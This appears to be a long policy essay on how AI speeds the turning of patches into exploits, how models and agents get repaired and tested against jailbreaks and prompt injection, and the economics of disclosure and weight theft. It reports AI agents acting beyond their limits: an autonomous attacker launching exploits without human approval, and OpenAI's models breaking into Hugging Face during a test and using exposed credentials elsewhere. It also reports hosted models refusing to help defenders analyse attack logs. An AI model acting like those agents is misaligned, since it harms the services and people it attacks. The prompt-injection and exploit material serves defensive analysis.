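Patching within a week or so protected companies almost completely when attackers took two months to exploit a flaw. If attackers take four days, most companies that patch at that pace are still open to attack. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that India's cybersecurity agency has asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where they can. That deadline is demanding, but it seems about right given the figures in the table.

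### How a patch helps attackers

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a program stores each user's name in a space meant for 64 characters but never checks the length. The fix adds one line that rejects longer names. By comparing the old and new versions, an attacker can find that line without searching the whole program, and guess that a longer name does something harmful in the old version.

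An n-day is a flaw with a published fix. Turning that fix into an exploit used to take a lot of skilled work, but according to Hindustan Times, Google says attackers now hand much of that work to AI. In November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a server left open to the internet. The system compared popular website software before and after each security fix to work out what had changed. It then wrote an attack and, without human approval, launched it at sites still running the old version. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved.

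Other cases show how little time users may have to install a patch. In August, the disclosure of two flaws in a system for managing office printers gave security researchers enough information to build working attacks with AI within a day. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker was attacking hundreds of organisations. In another case, someone published an early copy of corrected code for the programming language PHP before the official fix came out on 21 October, so attackers could start comparing it with the existing code before ordinary users had anything to install.

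Google's statistics also suggest that n-days are the main problem. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of 2026's flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase mainly to the rapid use of known high-risk flaws. Zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, though there were 22 in August.

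A supplier can't keep its customers safe by withholding a patch, because someone else may find the flaw. But the benefit of a patch now depends much more on how many customers install it in the first few days. A customer who waits six weeks may be at greater risk for most of that time than if the patch had not been published.

### Cheaper attacks

AI can help attackers find new flaws as well as study old ones. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password get past the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google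 reported the flaw to the tool's supplier first, which may have stopped them.

The flaw was an exception that a programmer had written into the login check, which contradicted the rest of the code. Traditional automated tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they would probably miss a program that runs without errors but accepts the wrong user. Google says leading models are good at finding such contradictions.

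Harder targets can also be exploited. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the security company XBOW took six days to combine three flaws in Google's Chrome browser into an attack that could run code on a Windows computer. Google has since fixed all three.

What matters to an attacker's budget is the cost of a working exploit, including the failed attempts:

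cost per exploit = tokens per attempt × price per token / chance that an attempt works

TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that underground shops resell stolen access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Suppose each attempt to turn a patch into an exploit takes 200 million tokens and one attempt in ten works. A working exploit would then take 2 billion tokens on average and cost between $200 and $50,000. RAND reported market prices for zero-days of $10,000 to $2.5 million. An n-day exploit is worth less because it works only on unpatched systems, but at a few hundred dollars each, an attacker could afford to make one for every important patch.

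Some attackers use cloud computing and AI at their victims' expense. TechRadar describes break-ins where criminals used up victims' allowances for both, running up bills of more than $100,000 a day. The worst losses reached $1 million before the victims removed the intruders.

Attackers may not need much skill either. ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, appeared online in July 2026, and its developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse. Copies still circulate, and the FBI says they let people with little technical expertise attack several targets at once. Hindustan Times reports that some ARTEX attacks went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. An attacker that fast who already had the exploit could still breach a company that meets the 12-hour patching target.

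AI isn't responsible for the whole trend, though. Mandiant's average had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, well before the cases above. In March 2026, Mandiant wrote that it didn't consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI. By Google's account, attackers who use AI still get in through familiar gaps, such as missing patches and stolen passwords.

The tools also have weaknesses. They generate a lot of network traffic, which helps defenders notice them, and they sometimes report targets that don't exist. After the PHP fix, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work, probably written with AI. Security teams still had to spend time testing them.

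### Does AI help defenders more?

Defenders can use the same abilities before attackers do. Google has an AI agent called Big Sleep that looks for flaws and another called CodeMender that fixes them. A supplier can also search its code before releasing it, when attackers usually can't see it.

Finding a flaw before attackers do isn't always enough, because customers still have to install the fix. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. According to Greig, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week.

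*Tipping the Scales* (2025), by Caleb Withers of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepts that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but gives a reason this might change. Automated security tools used to need little computing power, so a defender could run them on everything. The most capable AI models cost much more to run, especially if they work on a problem for a long time. A defender may be unable to afford to run them across its whole system, while an attacker can choose one part and search it thoroughly.

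Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, ten of which contain a flaw that an attacker could use. An AI search costs $5,000 per part and always finds any flaw. The defender has to spend $5 million to search every part. An attacker who searches parts at random and stops at the first flaw will check about 91 on average, at a cost of $455,000.

A partial search still helps the defender. Searching half the parts should remove about five of the ten flaws. An attacker who doesn't know which parts the defender searched then has to check about 167 on average to find a flaw, which costs $834,000. That might deter someone who expects to gain $500,000, but it wouldn't stop a state that wanted a frontier model's weights.

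Defenders can also share the cost of searching for flaws. If 10,000 companies use the same system, its supplier can search it once at a cost of $500 per customer. Attackers save in a similar way, because one flaw will work against every customer who hasn't installed the fix. So Withers' argument seems strongest for software that only one company uses, including the code that connects an agent to that company's own data. It is weaker for a leading AI developer, which has its own models and ample computing power to run them.

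Other researchers are reluctant to say whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect attack and defence, and concludes that there is no single answer. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is cautiously optimistic about the long run, provided that defenders keep investing. It expects limits on access to strong models to give defenders more time at most.

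Any average hides large differences between companies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. A well-equipped company might use AI to prove that its software is free of certain flaws, but trailing-edge organisations already struggle to install updates. If AI makes both finding and fixing flaws ten times faster, an organisation that still takes 43 days to install a fix gets most of the harm and little of the benefit.

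### Four repair cycles

Several parts of an AI system may need repair, and different people have to repair them. Only the times in the first row of this table come from outside sources. The others are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

| What needs repair | Who must act | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software under the weights | The supplier writes the fix and whoever runs the servers installs it | A median of 43 days for flaws in CISA's catalogue; 12 hours is the target for the most urgent |
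| A hosted model | The developer | Hours to add a filter; weeks or more to retrain and test the model |
| An agent built from several suppliers' parts | Each affected supplier, then the agent's builder, then sometimes the customer | Hours to withdraw a permission; often weeks for a full repair |
| Downloaded open weights | Everyone who has a copy | No end date |

A 43-day delay in repairing the software that model weights run on could give a thief enough time to copy them. In the earlier example of a limit on outgoing data, copying two terabytes at one megabyte a second took 23 days. A thief who broke in on the first day of the delay could finish with about 20 days left, unless someone noticed.

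Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases this can reach four months, according to PT Security's *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). At one megabyte a second, four months would be enough to copy the weights five times. A developer therefore has to search for intruders after patching a serious flaw, and shouldn't consider the weights safe until it has.

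A hosted model is easier to update because it runs on the developer's own servers. Customers don't have to install anything, although those who stay on an older version may keep the flaw until they switch. The developer also doesn't have to publish the new weights or filter, so attackers can't compare the two versions directly. They can still send prompts to see which attacks have stopped working, but that takes longer and gives the developer a chance to notice.

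Agents are slower to repair because their parts often come from different companies. Suppose a library that an agent uses to read documents has a flaw. The library's maintainers take three days to fix it, the company behind the agent software takes a week to adopt the new version, the agent's builder takes five days to test it, and the customer installs it two weeks later. The repair has taken 29 days, even though no one has been especially slow. The customer could have avoided most of those 29 days of exposure by stopping the agent, on the first day, from opening documents sent by strangers.

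Attackers have targeted these shared parts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who compromised AI software and the libraries it depends on, then tried to use them to enter companies' wider networks. TechRadar reports that suspected members of the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE edited configuration files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at cryptocurrency firms. Releasing a better model would not change those files, so each firm would have to find and repair them itself.

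Nobody can recall open weights after people have downloaded them. The developer can publish a safer version, which a company running the model as an agent has good reason to install, but someone who uses the model to commit crimes has a strong reason to keep the old one. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from a British defence think tank, describes open-weight models as beyond any developer's control, and the same is true of models whose weights have been stolen.

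Old equipment can also go unpatched. Hindustan Times reports that most of the French supermarket refrigeration systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older units that no longer received patches. Their owners could replace them, but an AI developer can't replace a criminal's copy of a model.

### Repairing a model is different from patching code

A software check that rejects names longer than 64 characters will reject every such name until someone changes the code. Training a model to ignore a malicious instruction gives no such guarantee, because it may fix the model's response to one wording without removing the underlying weakness. For example, the model may ignore "forward the password-reset links" but obey a polite request, supposedly from the IT department, to archive those links at an outside address.

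Majumdar and Chavan warn that later training can also undo a repair. A developer that improves a model's coding skills in June might reopen a flaw it closed in March. Keeping a record of the attack won't help unless someone tests the retrained model against it.

Testing an attack once isn't enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. To be 95 per cent confident that an attack works less than 1 per cent of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent tries with no successes. Testing a collection of 1,000 past attacks this way would take 300,000 tries after every update. At one cent each, they would cost $3,000, which is cheap for a large developer but may not be for a small company that updates its agent every day.

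Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that the defence must block and ordinary messages that it must let through. Without the ordinary messages, a filter that blocked everything would pass the test. They built a small version for an input filter, using software that checks the results like a mathematical proof. This check can show that the filter still blocks the attacks in the collection, but not whether it blocks other wordings.

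### How many tests it takes

Repairing a whole weakness can be far more valuable than blocking one wording of an attack. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks on an agent. Each test tries one at random, with equal probability, and the defender repairs each flaw as soon as a test finds it.

The first test is certain to find something. When k attacks remain, each test has a k/1,000 chance of finding one of them, so the next discovery takes 1,000/k tests on average. Adding up all these waits gives

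1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000)

or about 7,485 tests. The work gets much slower towards the end. The first 500 repairs take about 693 tests, the next 400 take about 1,605, and the last 100 take about 5,187. The very last attack takes 1,000 tests by itself.

Now suppose the attacks fall into ten equal families, and finding any member lets the defender repair the whole family. One family might contain every way of hiding an instruction in an invoice. The same calculation gives 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 tests. The next table adds two cases in between.

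| What each repair covers | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| One attack out of 1,000 | 7,485 |
| One of 100 families with ten attacks each | 519 |
| One of ten families with 100 attacks each, if half of all repairs fail | 59 |
| One of ten families with 100 attacks each | 29 |

At $10 a test, the defender would spend about $75,000 repairing the attacks one by one and about $290 repairing the ten families. It could afford to spend far more on each repair to make it cover a whole family. Even unreliable repairs are good value here, as long as a failed one doesn't undo earlier work.

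Some families are probably harder to find than others. Majumdar and Chavan show that the average number of rounds is at most the sum of 1/η over all the families, where η is the chance of finding a given family in one round. If nine families each have a 10 per cent chance and the tenth has a 0.1 per cent chance, the limit is 90 + 1,000, or 1,090 rounds, nearly all of them due to the rare family. A testing team that keeps finding the same nine may think it has almost finished, even though finding the tenth could take many more rounds.

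These results depend on three assumptions:

- Testers always have some chance of finding each attack that still works.
- When they find one, the defender repairs it before the next round.
- Later updates preserve every earlier repair.

The third assumption is especially doubtful for a model that the developer keeps training. Majumdar and Chavan don't calculate what happens if it fails, but a simple extension of their calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose the developer updates the model after each random test on the 1,000 attacks, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of reopening one old flaw. The number of working attacks will fall until each test also has a 5 per cent chance of finding one, which happens when about 50 are left. More random testing then only keeps the number from rising. The developer would do better to check old repairs before releasing each update.

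### When new attacks keep appearing

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of attacks, but the list grows as an agent gains new abilities. If the first assumption holds for each new attack from the moment it becomes possible, and the other two assumptions also hold, the defender will still eventually repair the flaw behind each attack, but may never have all of them repaired at the same time.

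If testers have a 1 per cent chance of finding a given attack in each round, the chance that it still works after n rounds is 0.99 to the power of n. That is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and about 1 per cent after 460. If one new attack becomes possible every round, the number of unrepaired attacks will settle at about 100, even though the defender eventually repairs each one. Doubling the chance of discovery or adding new abilities to the agent half as often would halve that number.

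Testers may also never find a flaw if they lose interest in old types of attack too quickly. If their chance of finding a particular attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on, they will certainly find it eventually, though it may take a very long time. If the chance falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, there is a 50 per cent chance that they never find it. A company that moves all its testers to each new feature could therefore leave an old flaw open indefinitely.

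Majumdar and Chavan include real attacks among the ways defenders discover flaws, but point out that a repair made afterwards can't prevent the original harm. For an email agent, the first victim might lose one password-reset link, and the repair could protect thousands of others. For model weights, the developer has to rely on its own testers and alarms to find the flaw before anyone finishes copying them.

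## How flaws and incidents are disclosed

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in companies' systems, and they can tell the company, tell everyone or keep quiet. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. This suits deployed agents well because a report can lead to a repair. A developer has much less reason to disclose a theft of its weights, because disclosure won't get them back.

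### Whether to report a flaw at all

Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, and many users install fixes late. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that a researcher might therefore do less harm by keeping quiet.

Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. Disclosing it leads to attacks on users who haven't installed the fix, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, there are no attacks. But if an attacker finds it, there will be a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, followed by the same public attacks once the flaw becomes known. If p_r is the chance of that rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost of attacks only when

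p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would cost $250,000 and public ones $1 million, p_r has to be above 80 per cent.

Rescorla looked for evidence about p_r in ICAT, a database of published flaws. If researchers were running out of flaws to find in a program, they should find fewer as it got older. He saw so little decline that he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that the supply of flaws is enormous and two people rarely find the same one. Even his most favourable estimate implied that finding half of a program's flaws takes about two and a half years.

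He also considered what happens if someone is certain to find every flaw eventually. People would still rather suffer the attacks later than now. If they discount future losses by 3 per cent a year, disclosure is worthwhile only when discovery by an attacker would do at least 12 per cent more damage than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, that threshold rises to about 52 per cent.

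Critics doubted that rediscovery was so rare. One wrote on a mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that researchers were reducing the number of flaws left to find in the operating system OpenBSD. He later added a note that a larger data set showed this decline starting later and happening more slowly.

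Under Rescorla's formula, the case for disclosure is much stronger for AI systems that one company controls. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer before anyone publishes it, so C_pub is close to zero and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies reporting the flaw. For a flaw in the servers that hold a model's weights, C_priv may be very large, because one secret attack is enough to steal them. If C_priv is nine times C_pub, reporting the flaw is worthwhile whenever the chance of rediscovery is above 10 per cent.

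### How long to give the supplier

A researcher who reports a flaw has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* as a game between a public body that sets the deadline and a supplier that chooses when to release a patch. They found that suppliers typically take longer than is best for society, and that a shorter deadline can make them release patches sooner. Giving a supplier more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

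This simplified version uses invented numbers. A patch that takes t days to make costs the supplier $3.6 million divided by t, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, customers lose an average of $1,000 a day to attackers who have found it themselves. If the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready, they lose $20,000 a day. The supplier bears only a ninth of these losses, through lost business.

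| Deadline | Patch ready | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 20 days | Day 40 | $89,000 | $425,000 | $514,000 |

The 60-day deadline is the best of those compared here, because a supplier that missed it would lose more in business than it saved by working slowly. A 20-day deadline is much worse. The supplier would find it cheaper to be 20 days late than to meet it, and its customers would be exposed for those 20 days.

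Customers need time to install a patch, though the example assumes they do it at once. This is a reason to hold back the details for a while after the patch comes out. Anthropic describes the software industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the supplier releases one early, and says its own policy follows this. Some open-source projects disclose flaws much sooner. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, notes that the security mailing lists where he discusses flaws accept a delay of no more than 14 days.

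### Rediscovery by AI

AI should make rediscovery more likely, since two people who run the same model on the same code will probably find more of the same flaws than two people who read the code themselves. It also lets many more people search. If 32 attackers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one found it would be 81 per cent, just enough to justify disclosure in the $250,000 example.

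The Decoder describes a case where secrecy failed. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found a flaw in Linux, known as Dirty Frag, and agreed to keep it private for five days while the organisations that distribute Linux prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. None of the distributions had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

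One case can't show how often separate searchers find the same flaw, and evidence from the best-known AI search for flaws suggests that it is uncommon. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software. After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined the project's public ledger and found only two flaws marked as duplicates. However, Anthropic had reported just 9.8 per cent of its findings to the software's maintainers, so many duplicates may not have come to light yet.

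AI also makes published flaws more dangerous by helping attackers turn patches into exploits, so more rediscovery doesn't settle the argument in favour of disclosure. If C_pub in the example doubles to $2 million and C_priv stays the same, p_r has to be above 89 per cent, instead of 80, to justify disclosure. Rescorla recommended wider use of automatic patching, which would lower C_pub, and his advice looks even better now.

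### Too many reports for too few maintainers

When an AI model finds a flaw, someone still has to check it and write a fix. Volunteers do this work for much of the world's open-source software.

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures from its dashboard quoted in Openwall (2026). VulnCheck later counted 202 flaws fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2,096 reported but not confirmed as fixed. If the two counts cover the same flaws, Anthropic sent about nine new reports for every new fix between them. Maintainers were fixing roughly 30 flaws a month, and at that rate they would need almost six years to clear the reports they already had. Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling anyone, so the backlog could be smaller.

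The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says there is "something fishy" about a project that finds so many flaws when almost none have patches. He criticises Anthropic for withholding the details and rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic attributes the lack of patches to overworked maintainers. In a passage reposted by longform.social, it says that several were severely short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports written by AI. This could explain the low number of fixes, but without more details outsiders can't tell how many of the unfixed flaws are serious.

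In the deadline example, more frequent rediscovery makes the best day for a patch earlier, while overworked maintainers make it later. If attackers find secret flaws more often and the daily loss rises from $1,000 to $4,000, the best day moves from day 60 to day 30. If making a patch becomes four times as expensive, it moves to day 120. If both happen, the best day is still day 60, but a 60-day deadline no longer works because the supplier would rather miss it and finish on day 80. According to The Decoder, a researcher named Anand thinks the 90-day window is outdated and wants suppliers to fix critical flaws immediately. A large company can do that by moving engineers from other work, but a volunteer with 50 reports and a full-time job can't, and publishing the flaws on schedule would mostly help attackers.

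Senders could help by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and including a tested patch with each one. That would move some of the work of checking from the maintainer to the sender, who can more easily take it on.

### What bounties pay for

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 40 per cent paid bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Another 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw, though this was true of only 8 per cent of model providers.

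Only 33 of the bounty programmes published what they paid for flaws in AI. Twenty used the same scale as for ordinary software flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics, and in 2025 OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional security findings to $100,000. According to RAND, a zero-day can sell for up to $2.5 million, but a bounty doesn't have to match that to attract researchers who would never sell to criminals.

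Bounties also attract people who submit AI-generated reports without checking them. If a project pays $500 for each real flaw and one in 20 of these reports is correct, a sender who spends $1 generating each report can expect to earn an average of $25 in bounties per report. If a maintainer on $60 an hour needs an hour to check each one, the project spends $1,200 on checking for every real flaw, plus the $500 bounty.

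One solution is a $30 deposit that the project returns if the flaw is real. The careless sender would then lose about $4.50 per report on average, while a careful researcher who was right four times out of five would still make more than $390, before counting their own time. The curl project, which makes a widely used file-transfer program, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Piao and colleagues found two companies that instead ask researchers to disclose their use of AI.

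### Flaws in models

A flaw in ordinary software usually gets a CVE number, a standard identifier that lets users check whether their version is affected. This is much harder to do with a jailbreak. The same prompt may work on models from five companies but only some of the time, and rewording it may get around each company's fix. A hosted model may also change without a new version number, so it isn't obvious what the identifier should refer to.

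Companies disagree about whether to accept reports of these flaws. Piao and colleagues found 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, and counted how many explicitly accepted or excluded each type.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
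| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small, but the pattern is that companies are keener to hear about attacks that copy their property than about jailbreaks, which may mostly harm other people. Companies also have practical reasons to exclude jailbreaks. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it may be "completely infeasible". OpenAI said that some issues "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded issues that nobody can reproduce consistently. Paying for each new wording of a jailbreak could be very expensive without making the model much safer. A company could instead pay only for new techniques that work on many requests, which would give researchers a reason to look for whole families of attacks.

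Researchers also have trouble finding out where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company, because companies rarely pass on the reports they receive.

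Longpre and colleagues therefore built a single form that can send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The form has six required questions and adds others that fit the case, such as how an attacker could use the flaw. Following earlier work by Longpre and others in 2025, it accepts every kind of AI flaw, including those that don't involve attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar system, in which a central body forwards reports to subscribers to a topic. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3.

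Sending a report to more companies makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking an unrepaired jailbreak, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. That risk is probably worth taking if all ten models are vulnerable and their developers can repair them within days, but not if only two are vulnerable. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would tempt attackers, so their system doesn't store the reports.

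OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the form, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to receive reports through it. There is no evidence yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Researchers also want legal protection. Testing a model's safeguards may break its terms of service, and the company could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 per cent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that didn't. But a company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the image as evidence may be a crime, and only one of the 12 reporting systems told people what to do then.

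Even a good report of a flaw in an open-weight model may achieve very little, because the developer can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. The security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Mindgard told Moonshot but hadn't heard back when CBS News reported the story.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Project Glasswing can be seen as a form of staged disclosure. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the supplier learns about one flaw before attackers do. Under Glasswing, selected companies get early access to a model that could reveal thousands of flaws, while the developer withholds the model from the public. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets approved defenders use its models with fewer restrictions on security work.

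The head start lasts only until attackers have an equally good model, and its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws and attackers can later find half of those left unfixed. If defenders fix 8 per cent in time, attackers will find 460 flaws instead of 500, so the head start will have achieved little. If defenders fix 80 per cent, attackers will find only 100.

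Glasswing's results for open-source software look more like the first case. After five months, VulnCheck found that only 0.8 per cent of all findings, including those Anthropic hadn't yet reported, had been fixed. The companies in the programme may have done much better with their own code, because they can assign paid engineers to fix it. A developer could also use early access to secure the servers that hold its weights.

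Early access doesn't help organisations that aren't on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, joined OpenAI's programme only after an attack showed that it needed access.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to investigate without knowing whose agents they were. The public learned in stages about the attack, which Fortune (2026) dates to 9–13 July.

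| Date | Public statement |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it doesn't know which model was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its own models carried out the attack during an internal test |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds details and names outside organisations that are helping with the review |
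| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI took about ten days after the break-in to confirm to Hugging Face that its models were behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. The companies also gave conflicting first accounts of how the agents got into Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

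Some delay is reasonable because early findings are often wrong, but victims can act on incomplete information. On 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys on a few other services, and that it was contacting the owners. Those owners would have benefited from a warning as soon as OpenAI suspected a problem, even if it couldn't yet explain the cause.

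For its investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they refused because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Tom's Hardware names the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no passwords or attack data left the company.

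A safeguard that refuses dangerous requests can thus also hinder defenders, who may discover this only during an attack. If a thief were copying a two-terabyte model at ten megabytes a second, delaying the investigation by a day would let the thief copy another 43 per cent of it. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards, but advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Applying for a trusted-access programme in advance would be another cheap precaution, though it wouldn't keep the attack data in-house.

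### Why a developer may hide a theft of weights

Hugging Face's users could protect themselves by replacing their tokens, but a developer's customers have nothing to replace if someone steals its model weights, so the developer may see little point in worrying them. By announcing the theft, it might lose customers and investors, reveal to other attackers that its security is weak, and alert the thief that the theft has been discovered. The developer may also be unsure whether the thief finished copying the weights.

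Other developers could still use the information. Suppose a thief got in through a supplier that four other developers also use. A warning would let each of them avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $200 million, so it would be worth $80 million to them in total. If going public would cost the victim $50 million, the group as a whole would gain $30 million, but the victim would bear the entire cost. A confidential warning would cost the victim far less, but it would still gain nothing directly, so it might not give one unless the law required it or it expected the others to do the same for it.

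### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to report some incidents, but they differ greatly on stolen weights.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover stolen weights if nobody has been hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied by its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Five days for a serious security breach | Yes; the code mentions the theft of weights |
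| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; the theft must have led to death or injury |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the United States | Four business days after deciding that the incident matters to investors | Yes, if it matters to investors |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | 72 hours | Only if personal data leaked too |

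The California rule doesn't cover the most likely kind of weight theft, in which a spy agency or rival quietly uses the model and nobody can connect the theft to an injury. The EU code is much better on this point, but signing it is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires them to report to the regulator, but not to the public or other developers.

For agents, the GDPR may matter more than any of the AI laws. An agent that leaks a customer's inbox has leaked personal data, so the company responsible usually has three days to tell the authorities. Longpre and colleagues also point to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once the rules for those systems apply, the deadline for reporting an incident will normally be 15 days.

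None of these deadlines helps with a theft that the developer hasn't noticed, because they run from when it becomes aware of the incident or, under the securities rules, decides that the incident is material. A developer that took 14 months to discover an intruder could comply with every rule in the table and still give its first warning 14 months after the break-in. Strict reporting rules could discourage a company from searching thoroughly for intrusions, unless the law also required it to monitor its systems.

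### What developers tell each other

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about flaws and threats. Outsiders can't see how much they exchange. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to their competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' systems too, and suggested competition as a reason.

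If five developers each find ten different jailbreaks a year, and all 50 work on every developer's model, each developer can repair only ten without sharing but 50 if everyone shares. However, a developer that keeps its own ten secret while the others share can also repair 50, while its rivals can repair only 40, which gives it a small advantage in selling a safer product. The group could expel members that never contribute, but it might struggle to tell a member that withholds jailbreaks from one that found none.

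Sharing news of a break-in is more urgent, because the same thief may already be inside another developer's network. A thief copying two terabytes at ten megabytes a second would finish in 2.3 days, so a developer that waited the five days the EU code allows before warning other developers could be too late to save their weights.

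## Who bears the loss, and who can change that

A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security if a theft would also harm other people. In the earlier example, a developer faced a 10 per cent chance of a theft that would cost it $1 billion, and its best extra budget was $25 million. Suppose the theft would also cost other people $3 billion, for a total of $4 billion. The same formula from the Gordon-Loeb model then gives

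(√(4 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 × $4 billion) − 1) / (4 × 10⁻⁸) = $75 million

| | Developer spends $25 million | Developer spends $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 5% | 2.5% |
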